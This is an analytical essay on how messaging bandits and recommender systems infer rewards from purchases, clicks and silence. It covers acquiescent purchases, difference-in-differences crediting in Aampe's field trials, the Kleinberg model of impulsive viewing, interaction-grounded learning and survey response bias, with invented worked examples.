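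The settlement uses behaviour to decide which members hadn't wanted Prime and should get refunds. The FTC explains that, under the revised order, members qualify if they used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period and either joined through one of the disputed screens or tried and failed to cancel online. By September 2026, Amazon had paid out more than $845 million. Low use is a sensible sign of an unwanted membership, and an app could record it for every customer, but it misses people who never meant to join and, once they were paying, ordered everything with free delivery. Fortune's *Amazon Prime settlement* (2025) reports that the original terms allowed the limit to rise until the refunds reached $1 billion, so the cut-off isn't an estimate of how unwilling members behave.

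### Measuring acquiescence in a bandit

These four cases show that acquiescence can account for a large share of what a company counts as success. None of them involved a bandit. The solicitors followed a script, Luguri and Strahilevitz designed their screens in advance, and the complaint describes decisions made by Amazon's managers. The cases therefore can't show how much acquiescence a learning system produces when it chooses the messages itself.

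The way companies score events gives some reason for concern. Aampe's *Event Scoring for AI Decisioning Agents* describes a system that counts a purchase as a full win, adding something to the cart as most of one, and unsubscribing as a loss. If a customer ignores five messages, the system keeps sending more, on the assumption that the right one hasn't been found yet. Aampe does limit some repeated requests, such as asking a person to refer a friend twice in a row. But if the sixth message sells a membership because the customer is worn down, that sale scores the same as one to a customer who was delighted to hear of the offer, and annoyance counts as a loss only when the customer unsubscribes.

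A company could measure the difference by adapting the tick-box from the Chicago experiment. Before the pressing message goes out, the app would give a random half of the customers an equally prominent choice between seeing the offer and skipping it for the month. If everyone who would have given in skips the offer, and everyone who wants a membership looks at it, purchases in that half fall from 90 per 1,000 customers to 55, and the drop of 35 per 1,000 is the number of acquiescent purchases. This method doesn't require return rates. By the usual statistical standards, about 860 customers in each half would be enough to detect the drop. For the gentle message, where purchases fall only from 60 to 55, each half would need about 34,000.

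Some customers will skip the offer by reflex and miss a membership they would have liked, so the drop will overstate how many purchases came from acquiescence. The company can check for this by counting heavily used memberships. Their number should hardly fall if the choice mainly removes unwilling buyers, just as the larger gifts held up in Chicago.

The experiment's average for each message is enough to correct the reward, even though it doesn't identify the customers who gave in. With a penalty of 1.5 for each acquiescent purchase, the average reward per sale is 0.875 after the gentle message and 0.42 after the pressing one. Per 1,000 customers, the gentle message scores 52.5 and the pressing one 37.5. The penalty doesn't come from any data, so someone at the company has to set it by deciding how bad it is to sell people things they don't want.

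## Whether the message caused the purchase

Some of the people who buy after a message would have bought without it. The *incremental effect* of a message is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the food-delivery app has two groups of customers who respond differently to tonight's message:

| Customers | Order without a message | Order after a message | Extra orders per 1,000 messages | Share of orders caused by the message |
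|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 20% | 21% | 10 | 5% |
| Occasional | 5% | 9% | 40 | 44% |

A learner that counts orders after messages ranks frequent customers above occasional ones, because 21% of them order after a message, compared with 9% of occasional customers. If the app can send only 1,000 messages tonight, sending them to frequent customers would gain 10 orders, 30 fewer than sending them to occasional customers.

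A contextual bandit can avoid this mistake if sending nothing is one of its actions, because it then has data on the 20% and the 5% who buy without a message. A small effect on people who buy often is still hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, the app needs about 25,600 customers with the message and as many without it to tell 21% from 20%, but only about 640 of each to tell 9% from 5%.

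Companies without such data have to guess whom to message, and they often choose the customers most likely to leave. Ascarza argued in a paper that won an award from the American Marketing Association (2019) that a company should instead target the people whose behaviour its offer will change most.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) compared several ways of choosing which students to remind. They used a 2017 trial at the City University of New York, in which a random half of 25,167 students got extra emails and texts about renewing their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated how much of this gain would remain if the university could remind only half of the students.

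| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| Those least likely to apply unprompted | less than a third |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a flexible model | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, estimated by a simple model | 75% |

The simple model assumed that reminders multiply everyone's odds of applying by the same factor, so it predicted that students with a middling chance of applying would gain the most. Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked well. A learner that just counted applications after reminders would therefore have chosen good targets here, but the university could only find this out by not sending some students the extra reminders.

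### Renewals and one-time events

Some events happen on a fixed date whatever the company sends. Wheeler's *Choosing Target Events for Agentic Learning*, written for Aampe, gives the example of a message on 29 June and a subscription renewal on 1 July. The renewal was due anyway, so a learner that treats it as a reward learns when renewals are due rather than which messages work. A message can still affect a renewal by persuading a customer not to cancel, but the reward arrives on the renewal date, not when the customer decides to stay. If a message on 2 June persuaded the customer, a learner with a seven-day window gives that message no credit and instead credits whatever it sent in the last week of June.

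One-time events, such as linking a bank card, cause a different error. Suppose a weekly message persuades 30% of the customers who haven't yet linked a card to link one. Out of 1,000 customers, 300 link a card in the first week, 210 in the second and 147 in the third. If the app divides by 1,000 each time, the measured rate falls from 30% to 14.7%, although the message is just as persuasive in the third week as in the first. A new message that started in week three would look bad for the same reason. The app can instead divide by the number of customers who haven't yet linked a card, but those who remain after several weeks are probably the least willing.

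Wheeler adds events that are possible only in certain circumstances, such as referring a friend, which requires having a friend to refer. These can work as rewards if the app messages only people who can do them. Purchases work better because customers can make them repeatedly and at almost any time.

### How Aampe credits a message

Aampe's system estimates an incremental effect for each message to each customer. Abboud and colleagues describe the calculation, which works as follows:

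1. The system adds up what the customer did in a fixed period after the message. Events that are more common when a purchase or other goal follows have higher weights.
2. It reduces the weight of each event according to its distance in time from the message, halving it at regular intervals.
3. It calculates the same score for an equally long period before the message and subtracts it.
4. It calculates the before-and-after change for similar customers who did not get the message, and subtracts that too.
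5. It converts the result into a success or a failure. Thompson sampling then uses these successes and failures to choose the next message.

Economists call the first four steps a *difference-in-differences* design. With Y for the score, the estimated effect is

ΔY = (Y after − Y before, messaged) − (Y after − Y before, unmessaged).

Suppose viewing a restaurant's page has a weight of 1.1, adding a dish to the basket has a weight of 2, and each weight halves for every six hours between the action and the message. A customer viewed one page six hours before the message, so her score before it was 0.55. She viewed another page just after the message (1.1) and added a dish to her basket six hours after it (1.0), so her score after it was 2.1, a rise of 1.55. Over the same hours, as dinner approached, the average score of similar customers who got no message rose from 0.5 to 1.3. The message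 gets credit for the difference between the two rises, 1.55 − 0.8 = 0.75.

This is a clear improvement on counting everything that follows a message, because it removes the dinner-time rise. Wheeler (2025), in *How Aampe's Agents Use Causal Analysis to Measure Impact Amidst External Messaging*, says the agents also account for what is normal for each customer. If another system sends messages to a customer, the company can add those messages to the record of events.

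Converting each effect to a success or failure discards its size. Suppose one message raises the score by 0.2 for 60% of customers, while another raises it by 3 for 20%, and neither changes anything for the rest. The second message has the larger average gain, 0.6 against 0.12, but the first succeeds three times as often, so the app will favour it. Abboud and colleagues chose this version because it is easier to interpret, but they also describe one that keeps the size.

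The score is also still a proxy, so a message that sends curious people to browse can raise it without selling anything.

### Customers who would have changed anyway

Difference-in-differences assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the message, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2022), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, show that this assumption is likely to fail when past outcomes influence who gets the treatment. For example, people often enter job training after a fall in earnings, so an ordinary recovery can look like an effect of the training.

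Suppose an app messages customers who usually order twice a week but ordered nothing last week because they were on holiday. To learn whether the message worked, the app compares them with customers who got no message and also ordered nothing last week, but who usually order only once a month. Without any message, the first group would return to two orders a week and the second to about a quarter of an order. The app would therefore credit the message with 1.75 weekly orders per customer that the message did not cause. This return to normal after an unusual week is called *regression to the mean*. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching people on their earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. In this example, adjusting for each customer's usual order rate should remove much of the error.

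Timing can cause a similar error. The system that Jeunen and colleagues tested picks sending times to fit each customer's habits. If a customer orders at seven most Fridays and the app messages her at six, her order comes soon after the message. Unless the comparison customers have the same Friday habit, the app attributes the order to the message and learns to send messages on Fridays at six.

Better matching can't be relied on to show whether a message caused a purchase. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) proves that, if nothing restricts how people are selected for treatment, the parallel-trends assumption holds only when the untreated trend is unrelated, on average, to the hidden factors behind selection. Aampe says in *A Fundamental Difference* that its system chooses recipients strategically, not at random. It advises clients who want to test the system as a whole to assign customers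 to it randomly.

The estimated effect of a message also depends on which customers the recipients are compared with. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (Wheeler, 2023) describes an earlier Aampe method that matched each recipient with a similar customer who had received a message two to eight days before the recipient's, but none from the day before it to the day after. On a large shopping app, the method credited messages with 0.3% of purchases by people who had also bought in the past week, and 29.4% of purchases by people who had last bought 8 to 30 days earlier. The pattern resembles the one for frequent and occasional customers above. But these figures compare a new message with a slightly older one, not with no message. If the older message was still bringing in purchases, the figures are too low, and if it had annoyed people, they are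 too high. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) drops groups that were already treated at the start, because they are not useful for comparison without further assumptions.

Advertising research gives an idea of how large such errors can be. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomised experiments on Facebook and tried to recover the results without the control groups, by comparing people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user. (Moakler works for Facebook's owner, Meta.) For purchases and similar outcomes, the median effect in the experiments was a 5% increase. The median estimate was 64% with a standard matching method and 24% with a newer machine-learning method. Neither is Aampe's method, which subtracts each person's earlier behaviour, although both used past purchases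 as inputs. Still, the study gives little reason to trust a matched comparison just because the company knows a lot about its customers.

The app has a safer option because Thompson sampling already randomises its choices. If sending no message is one of the actions and the app records the probability of each choice, it can use those probabilities to weight the results and compare messages with silence directly, without assuming parallel trends.

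### What Aampe's trials measured

Aampe has published three large field trials, all by its own employees. Each randomly assigned users to either the agents or the client's usual messaging.

Abboud and colleagues report a three-week trial covering four features of the ride-hailing and food-delivery app, with 6.4 million users. The share of users who bought or signed up rose by about 0.1 to 0.45 percentage points, depending on the feature. The value of purchases rose by 14% to 23% for one feature and by 25% to 43% for another, while for a third the interval included zero.

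Both groups kept getting the app's usual notifications, and one group also got the agents' notifications. So the gains may come partly from sending more notifications, not only from choosing them well. A third group that got the same number of extra notifications, without personalisation, would have separated the two explanations.

The analysis then lost part of the benefit of random assignment by matching users who had received at least one message with users in the control group who had not, rather than comparing the whole groups. Some of the messages were cards inside the app that appeared only after the user did something there, so people who received a card were already active.

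Suppose, for example, that the cards have no effect. In each group of 1,000 users, 300 open the app and 10% of them buy something, while 1% of the other 700 buy. Both groups make 37 purchases, so a comparison of whole groups correctly finds no difference. But suppose the analysis instead compares the 300 people who saw a card with matched control users, and the matching only partly picks out the people who opened the app. If only 5% of the matched users buy, the cards seem to double purchases.

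Comparing whole groups avoids this error, but the result is noisy if the messages reach only a few people. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) describes a solution, which is to record each time someone in the control group would have seen the advertisement and compare those people with the ones who did see it. Google, where Nubbemeyer works, runs the method on its advertising network. In a test for an online sports shop, advertisements aimed at people who had already looked at the shop's products raised purchases by about 11%. A messaging app could keep the same kind of record for its cards.

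The 11-month trial by Jeunen and colleagues has a stronger design because it compares whole groups of lapsed users throughout. Marketers supplied new content for the first four months and then stopped.

| Change from the usual messages | First four months | Next seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the app opened from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any positive activity | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) |
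| Days with a purchase or similar event | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The effect shrinks as the measure gets closer to a sale. Opens from notifications can rise even if nobody visits more often, because people who would have tapped the app's icon anyway tap the notification instead. The 0.3% rise in purchase days, or three more for every 1,000 that lapsed customers would otherwise have had, is small but probably real. In the later period, the interval runs from −0.07% to +0.47%, so the trial doesn't establish that the agents still increased purchases.

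Jeunen and colleagues calculate that the gain in purchase days fell by 26% after the marketers stopped, and they take the decline across their measures as evidence of the marketers' value. But the drop in the purchase gain, from 0.3% to 0.2%, is well within the margins of error. The two periods also came one after the other, so the effect of the marketers' absence is hard to separate from that of the messages losing their novelty.

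Since the control group got the client's usual messages, the trial measures how much better the agents were than those messages. It can't show how many purchases either kind of message caused compared with sending no message. Randomly assigned groups can also affect each other. Aampe gives the example of customers in one group using up an offer before the control group can get it, which exaggerates the difference between the groups.

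### Purchases moved forward in time

A message can lead a customer to buy today instead of next week. For example, the third trial, reported in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025), divided 6.4 million users of a tax-filing service equally between Aampe's agents and the service's usual campaigns for two months. People in the agents' group filed earlier. The gap between the groups was largest from three weeks to one week before the national deadline, and it had closed by the deadline.

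With some invented numbers, the result looks like this for 1,000 people in each group:

| Time before the deadline | Filed, usual campaigns | Filed, agents | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 200 | 210 | 10 |
| One week | 350 | 400 | 50 |
| None | 600 | 600 | 0 |

A company that stopped counting a week before the deadline would report 50 extra returns, a gain of 14%, even though those 50 people would have filed a week later without the messages. Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake, because the messages did cause them to file by the date the counting stopped.

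Jeunen and Wheeler argue that earlier filing is a success in its own right because it spreads the work and relieves customer support. That is reasonable for a tax service, but a restaurant usually gains nothing when a customer orders on Thursday instead of Friday, and the app loses money if it used a discount to move the order. A bandit with a 24-hour reward can't distinguish a moved order from a new one. If a message brings 40 extra orders tonight and 30 fewer over the following week, the bandit's reward includes all 40, although the company gains only 10. To measure that net gain, the company has to keep comparing the same random groups until the later shortfall has had time to appear.

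The financial-aid trial may involve the same effect. Its deadline was not binding, so some students who applied in time because of a reminder might otherwise have applied later.

The tax trial also found 21% fewer unsubscribes from the agents' emails than from the usual ones, after adjusting for how many emails people received. This is encouraging, since the company can't email people after they unsubscribe. But the agents chose whom to email and when, so they may have written more often to people who were unlikely to unsubscribe. Comparing the total share of people who unsubscribed in each randomly assigned group would be safer. The paper also attributes the result to the agents learning when not to send, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the fall did not come from sending fewer messages.

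### Caused by the message but not wanted

Even a perfect estimate of the incremental effect does not show why the customer bought. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 customers would buy the yearly membership if the app sent nothing, all because they want it. An acquiescent purchase is one that a customer makes by giving in.

| Per 1,000 customers | Gentle message | Pressing message |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | 60 | 90 |
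| Purchases without a message | 50 | 50 |
| Purchases caused by the message | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, wanted | 5 | 5 |
| Of these, acquiescent | 5 | 35 |

Subtracting the 50 removes the people who bought after a message but would have bought anyway. A purchase made only to stop the messages still counts as incremental, because the customer would not have bought without them.

The correction therefore makes the pressing message look better relative to the gentle one. The pressing message sells one and a half times as many memberships, but causes four times as many purchases. Acquiescent purchases make up 39% of the memberships it sells and 88% of the purchases it causes. It leads by 30 purchases with or without the correction, so a bandit choosing between the two will pick it in both cases. But if the company uses the incremental effect to decide how much to spend on each message, it will put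 most of its budget into the one that works mainly by wearing people down.

The app can count the extra purchases that people wanted by adding a random group that gets no message to the earlier experiment, in which customers could easily skip the offer. If that experiment works as intended, the pressing message no longer has an advantage among customers who can skip. They make 55 purchases per 1,000 with either message, compared with 50 with no message.

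## Inferring satisfaction from clicks, reactions and silence

Giving customers an easy way to skip an offer shows how many of them, on average, give in to a message. But a bandit learns from individual taps, orders and silences, and a pleased customer can leave the same record as an annoyed one. *Latent satisfaction* is how a customer feels about what the app showed her. The app never observes it directly, so it has to infer it from what she does.

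### One event, several causes

Suppose the food-delivery app sends each of two messages to 1,000 customers. The first is "Something strange has opened on your street", and the second is "A new Korean restaurant delivers to your street".

| Reason for tapping the message | "Something strange" | "Korean restaurant" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to order | 30 | 60 |
| Curious | 50 | 8 |
| Annoyed, and looking for the notification settings | 20 | 2 |
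| All taps | 100 | 70 |

A bandit rewarded for taps will choose the first message, although only half as many people tapped it because they wanted to order.

Silence is just as ambiguous. A customer who doesn't respond may dislike the message, may not have seen it, or may have just eaten. She may even have found it useful. A message like "Your usual noodle place is closed tonight" can save her from opening the app, but the log will record her silence as a 0.

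People sometimes click on things they dislike. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study of online news reading (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018) in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. An earlier workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), cites the same study for the finding that readers disliked half of what they clicked on, which presumably includes milder dislike.

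Later behaviour can help separate the causes. *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (2023) analysed more than 10 million sessions on a large news service. Low-quality articles had a higher median click rate than high-quality ones, but readers were less likely to scroll to the end of them. Viewing time is harder to interpret because it depends partly on a page's topic, length and readability. Many companies still count a click as meaningful if the reader stays for at least 30 seconds.

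The same action can also mean different things from different people. Studies that Maghakian and colleagues cite found that older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and that men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. A system that rewards every click equally will therefore learn mostly from the people who click a lot.

### When more use means less value

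A customer who keeps watching may wish she had stopped. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one that considers what she really wants. They assume the company wants to make her happy, so any failure in the model comes from misreading her behaviour, not from greed.

Suppose the food-delivery app adds a feed of short cooking videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

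- v is the average value of a video to her considered self, while she is still interested.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each video, that her considered self still has something to gain from more.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to her impulsive self, which makes her watch the next one whether or not she wants to.

Her considered self is interested for an average of 1 / (1 − q) videos. After that, she watches another p / (1 − p) on impulse, and each of these costs her W. The averages for a whole session are

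videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

If the net value is below zero, her considered self doesn't open the feed at all. The table sets W to 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard to stop watching | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
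| Padded out | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Even harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second, third and fourth feeds all roughly double the length of a session, but only the second makes the customer better off. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these changes it has made. If it keeps making the feed harder to stop watching, sessions get longer until the customer abruptly gives up the feed, as the last row shows.

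Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content people use most can differ from the content most valuable to them in only two ways. The most-used content is either harder to stop watching (a higher p), or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item (a higher q and a lower v). A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second if one short video would have been enough. Use is a good guide to value when no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable.

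A higher p can increase net value, because videos that appeal to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + p instead of 2. Net value then peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and sessions last 12 videos. Sessions are longest, at about 30 videos, when p is 0.95, but net value is then zero. If a company raised p from a low level, session length and net value would rise together at first, but the company couldn't tell from its session data when net value began to fall.

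A small survey can show which case applies. If satisfaction rises with the length of a session and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to stop watching. The company can also ask how many videos people had wanted to watch. If they wanted to watch 10 on average but watched 19, then p / (1 − p) is 9 and p is 0.9.

The paper presents a theory but no experiment. It assumes that people know roughly what a visit is worth to them and that the considered self decides whether to visit. Push notifications weaken the second assumption, since they may prompt people to open the app on impulse. The model also gives no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys, and someone who values an aimless evening of videos for its own sake could reasonably object.

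### Working back from behaviour to preference

In a later paper, *The Inversion Problem*, the same three researchers and a colleague argue more broadly that companies should use behaviour to infer a mental state instead of just predicting more behaviour (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). They compare behavioural data to sonar, where a submarine's commander needs a physical model to turn an echo's return time into a distance. Interpreting a click similarly requires a psychological model of what makes people click. More click data improves the prediction of clicks but doesn't supply that model.

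Their main evidence is a 2022 audit of Facebook that two of the four co-wrote. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower than posts from friends of the same race, even after the audit allowed for how interested users were in the posts. When asked, users valued both kinds about equally. The list of suggested friends, where people choose more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed had learned from quick, automatic choices that people would not endorse on reflection.

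Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviours, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate ones, such as reading it to the end. When they diverge, clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction, then applying the result to everyone with similar features. Giving more weight to deliberate behaviours reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and they acknowledge that formal methods for combining psychology with machine learning don't yet exist. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, go further and propose algorithms that help people work out what they want.

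### Learning without seeing the reward

*Interaction-grounded learning*, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, infers satisfaction from statistical patterns and needs no psychological model. The learner observes the context x, chooses an action a and receives feedback y, such as a tap, a saved restaurant or silence. The reward r is the customer's satisfaction, which the learner never observes. Early versions assumed that everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues adapted the method to recommendation by allowing each person to express satisfaction differently.

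Their idea is to guess, from a customer's feedback, what the app had shown her. Suppose the app recommends one of five restaurants at random to customers in a certain context. The noodle place pleases them 60% of the time, and each of the other four pleases them 5% of the time. These customers read the menu to the end when they are pleased, and only then. Before any feedback, the chance that the app showed the noodle place is 20%. If a customer reads the whole menu, that chance rises to

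0.60 / (0.60 + 4 × 0.05) = 75%.

The learner treats feedback as meaningful when it more than doubles the probability the learner assigns to the item shown, here from 20% to above 40%. Reading the noodle place's whole menu therefore earns a reward. The learner doesn't need to be told that reading the menu is a good sign, and for other customers the sign might be a screenshot. Silence that is equally common after every restaurant leaves the probability at 20% and earns no reward.

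The factor of two comes from Bayes' rule. If feedback depends only on the customer and her reaction, then

P(a | y, x) = Σᵣ P(r | y, x) × P(r | a, x) P(a | x) / P(r | x).

If the feedback also reveals her reaction exactly, only one term of the sum remains. For an indifferent reaction, r = 0, that term is

P(a | y, x) = P(r = 0 | a, x) P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x).

The first factor in the numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1. If customers are indifferent more than half the time, the denominator is greater than ½, so the whole expression is less than 2 P(a | x). Therefore, if the feedback more than doubles the probability of the item, the customer can't have been indifferent.

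The reverse doesn't hold, because when a customer reads the sushi place's whole menu, the chance that the app had shown her the restaurant is only 0.05 / 0.80, or about 6%. The learner gives no reward, although the customer was pleased.

The argument needs three assumptions:

1. Given the customer and her reaction, the feedback doesn't depend on the item. She may express pleasure in her own way, but it has to be the same way for noodles and for sushi.
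2. If the app chose at random, people would be indifferent more than half the time.
3. Each kind of feedback comes from only one kind of reaction. Accidental taps break this rule, and Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that they happen in real data.

A working system usually chooses well enough that pleased reactions aren't rare. The learner therefore reweights its records by their propensities to approximate a system that chose every item equally often. It then passes the inferred rewards to an ordinary contextual bandit.

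### Why indifference needs its own state

Strong dislike can identify an item as well as strong liking can. If customers in some context unsubscribe only after one particular message, an unsubscription is strong evidence that the message was sent, and a learner that distinguishes only "satisfied" from "not satisfied" will treat the unsubscription as a reward. Maghakian and colleagues found that such a learner sometimes optimised for obviously negative feedback in real data. They therefore use three states: satisfied (1), indifferent (0) and dissatisfied (−1).

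The doubling rule can separate indifference from the other two states, but it can't separate satisfaction from dissatisfaction. To separate those two, the company has to name a signal that dissatisfied people sometimes give and satisfied people never do, such as pressing a dislike button. When the rule detects a strong reaction, the learner records −1/α if this signal is present and 1 if it isn't, where α is the company's guess at the share of dissatisfied people who give the signal.

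Suppose one in five dissatisfied people presses "dislike" and the other four skip to the next item. The press counts as −5 and each skip can count as +1, for a total of −1, so an item that only annoys people still scores below zero. But each dissatisfied person lowers the score by only 0.2 on average, while each satisfied person can raise it by 1.

The workshop paper tested the two designs on simulated users who could be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. The two-state learner alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. The three-state learner soon settled on pleasing them, even though they expressed 80% of their dissatisfaction by skipping. The three-state learner took longer to learn when dislikes were rarer.

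### Simulated news readers and a real image service

Maghakian and colleagues first checked whether the method can learn personal styles. They simulated 100 users who replied with 100 different words, half good and half bad. Half of the users reversed the words' meanings. The learner correctly separated both the words and the users into two groups.

A second simulation used posts from 2016 on the Facebook pages of five American news outlets and treated each outlet's readers as a separate context. The team compared the three-state method with two bandits that had fixed rewards, one for emoji reactions and one for comments, both modelled on signals that Facebook had favoured in its own ranking. Only the three-state method consistently chose posts that readers of all five outlets enjoyed. Readers of CBS News and CNN often used emoji to show displeasure, so the emoji bandit's choices displeased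 them. The comment bandit did well for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*.

This study is good evidence that a fixed reward can fail some groups, but a weak test of the new method. The team estimated each group's hidden reactions from totals of comments, shares and emoji. They then generated feedback that depended only on the reader group and the reaction, so the method's main assumption was true by design. The method also treated the angry emoji as a sure sign of dissatisfaction, but real readers may be angry at the news yet glad they saw it.

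The real-world test used an unnamed image-recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Three of the paper's six authors work for Microsoft Research. The service's existing bandit used a reward that engineers had built by hand from several signals. The table shows changes from a baseline, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Learner | Baseline | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
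| Three states | hand-made reward | +6.7% (−0.1 to +15.2) | +2.9% (−1.5 to +5.4) | +7.2% (−24.9 to +27.4) |
| Two states | hand-made reward | +0.5% (−7.4 to +9.1) | −5.1% (−8.6 to −1.2) | +33.7% (+14.1 to +55.7) |
| Three states | unclear | +1.0% (0.0 to +2.0) | +2.6% (+0.6 to +4.9) | −8.2% (−11.0 to −4.5) |
| Bandit rewarded for clicks | unclear | −2.1% (−3.2 to −1.0) | −4.1% (−6.5 to −2.3) | +31.1% (+23.4 to +34.8) |

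The three-state method matched the hand-made reward but did not beat it, since all three intervals in the first row include zero. According to the paper's discussion, the method outperformed the hand-made reward, but the caption to these results describes the two as equivalent. The results don't establish a close match either, because the interval for dislikes runs from a quarter fewer to a quarter more. Matching the hand-made reward is still useful because engineers didn't have to weight the signals by trial and error.

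The last two rows come from different dates than the other rows. The paper gives their baseline as the bandit rewarded for clicks, which can't be right, because that bandit has its own row with nonzero changes. The two rows can still be compared with each other. Compared with the bandit rewarded for clicks, the three-state method got about 3% more clicks, 7% more likes and 30% fewer dislikes.

The team judged success by clicks, likes and dislikes, so these figures don't measure satisfaction. The team had to assume it already knew what these signals meant.

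### What the later proofs cover

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first guarantees for the method in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They proved that regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. With eight times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is four times as large, so the bound on average regret per round halves.

They also found a flaw in the doubling rule. With limited data, the learner may estimate a chance of 41% when the true figure is 39%, and a sharp cut-off at 40% then turns this small error into a full reward. Their version raises the reward gradually. In the restaurant example, it would give no reward below 49%, a partial reward between 49% and 75%, and a full reward from 75%. If the probabilities are exact, this reward is correct for the best action and never too high for the others. Missing a customer's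 pleasure at the sushi place therefore does no harm, because the noodle place is still the right choice.

The proofs still assume that feedback doesn't depend on the item, and they cover only two states. The three-state version, which real recommendations seem to need, has no such guarantee.

The same four researchers later extended the method to decisions with several steps, such as a conversation or booking in which the customer reacts only at the end (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*). In this setting, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), and the method worked in tests on simulated data and on records of real bookings.

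Unlike in a month of daily messages, the reward in this setting depends only on the last state and action, so earlier irritation counts only if the last state records it. The actions must also change the state in the same way for every customer, whereas some people mute an app after one pressing message and others never do. Finally, the theory requires the company to supply a value for states in which no action makes a difference. If a customer has muted the app, she responds to every message with silence, so the company cannot learn from her responses how satisfied she is.

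### A pressing message breaks the main assumption

A message that pressures a customer can change what she does without changing how satisfied she is. This violates the assumption that feedback depends only on the customer and her satisfaction, and the resulting error biases the system towards such messages.

Suppose the app offers its membership through five messages, chosen at random. After any of them, 2% of customers buy because they want the membership. After the pressing message, another 8% give in and buy without wanting it (an acquiescent purchase). The pressing message therefore accounts for 10 of every 18 purchases.

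| Message | Purchases per 100 sends | Chance that a purchase followed this message | Inferred reward per 100 sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | 10 | 56% | 10 |
| Each of the other four | 2 | 11% | 0 |

Only a purchase after the pressing message passes the 40% threshold. The learner therefore treats purchases by people who gave in to pressure as satisfaction, and ignores every purchase after the other four messages, even though people wanted all of those purchases. A bandit that counted all purchases would have given those four messages some credit.

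Choosing a negative signal, such as returns, doesn't solve the problem. A signal of dissatisfaction must never come from satisfied customers, but in the earlier membership example, 5% of the people who wanted the membership returned it. Most people who gave in kept it, so their feedback looked the same as that of people who wanted it.

Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on the content as well as the person. They say the problem has no practical solution if feedback can depend on both in any way, but may have one if the dependence is limited. A company could make the assumption more plausible by letting the learner choose only among messages that put similar pressure on people. It would still need an experiment, such as the one with the skip button, to identify those messages.

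### Asking customers directly

A survey question such as "Are you glad you ordered?" measures satisfaction more directly than a click does, but few people answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommendation system at Google, where all eight authors worked. The system asks people to rate something they recently used, and about 2% of the surveys get a reply. At that rate, if the food-delivery app asked 1,000 customers a month about one message each, it would get 20 answers for 30,000 messages. Google therefore trains a model on the answers to predict satisfaction with everything else, and ranks items by both predicted satisfaction and predicted engagement.

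The people who reply to surveys aren't typical. In Google's data, response rates rose with ratings. Suppose the app surveys 1,000 pleased customers and 1,000 displeased ones, and 3% of the pleased customers and 1% of the displeased ones reply. The app gets 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so satisfaction looks like 75% when it is 50%.

Christakopoulou and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of the chance that the person replies. One neural network predicts both the rating and that chance. If the predicted chances are right, the 30 good ratings count as 30 / 0.03 = 1,000 and the 10 bad ones as 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which gives the correct 50%.

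The correction works only to the extent that the known facts about customers explain who replies. If pleased and displeased customers look identical in the data, the model predicts a 2% chance of replying for both. All the answers then get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 75%. Google also caps the weights, which makes the estimates more stable but leaves some of the bias.

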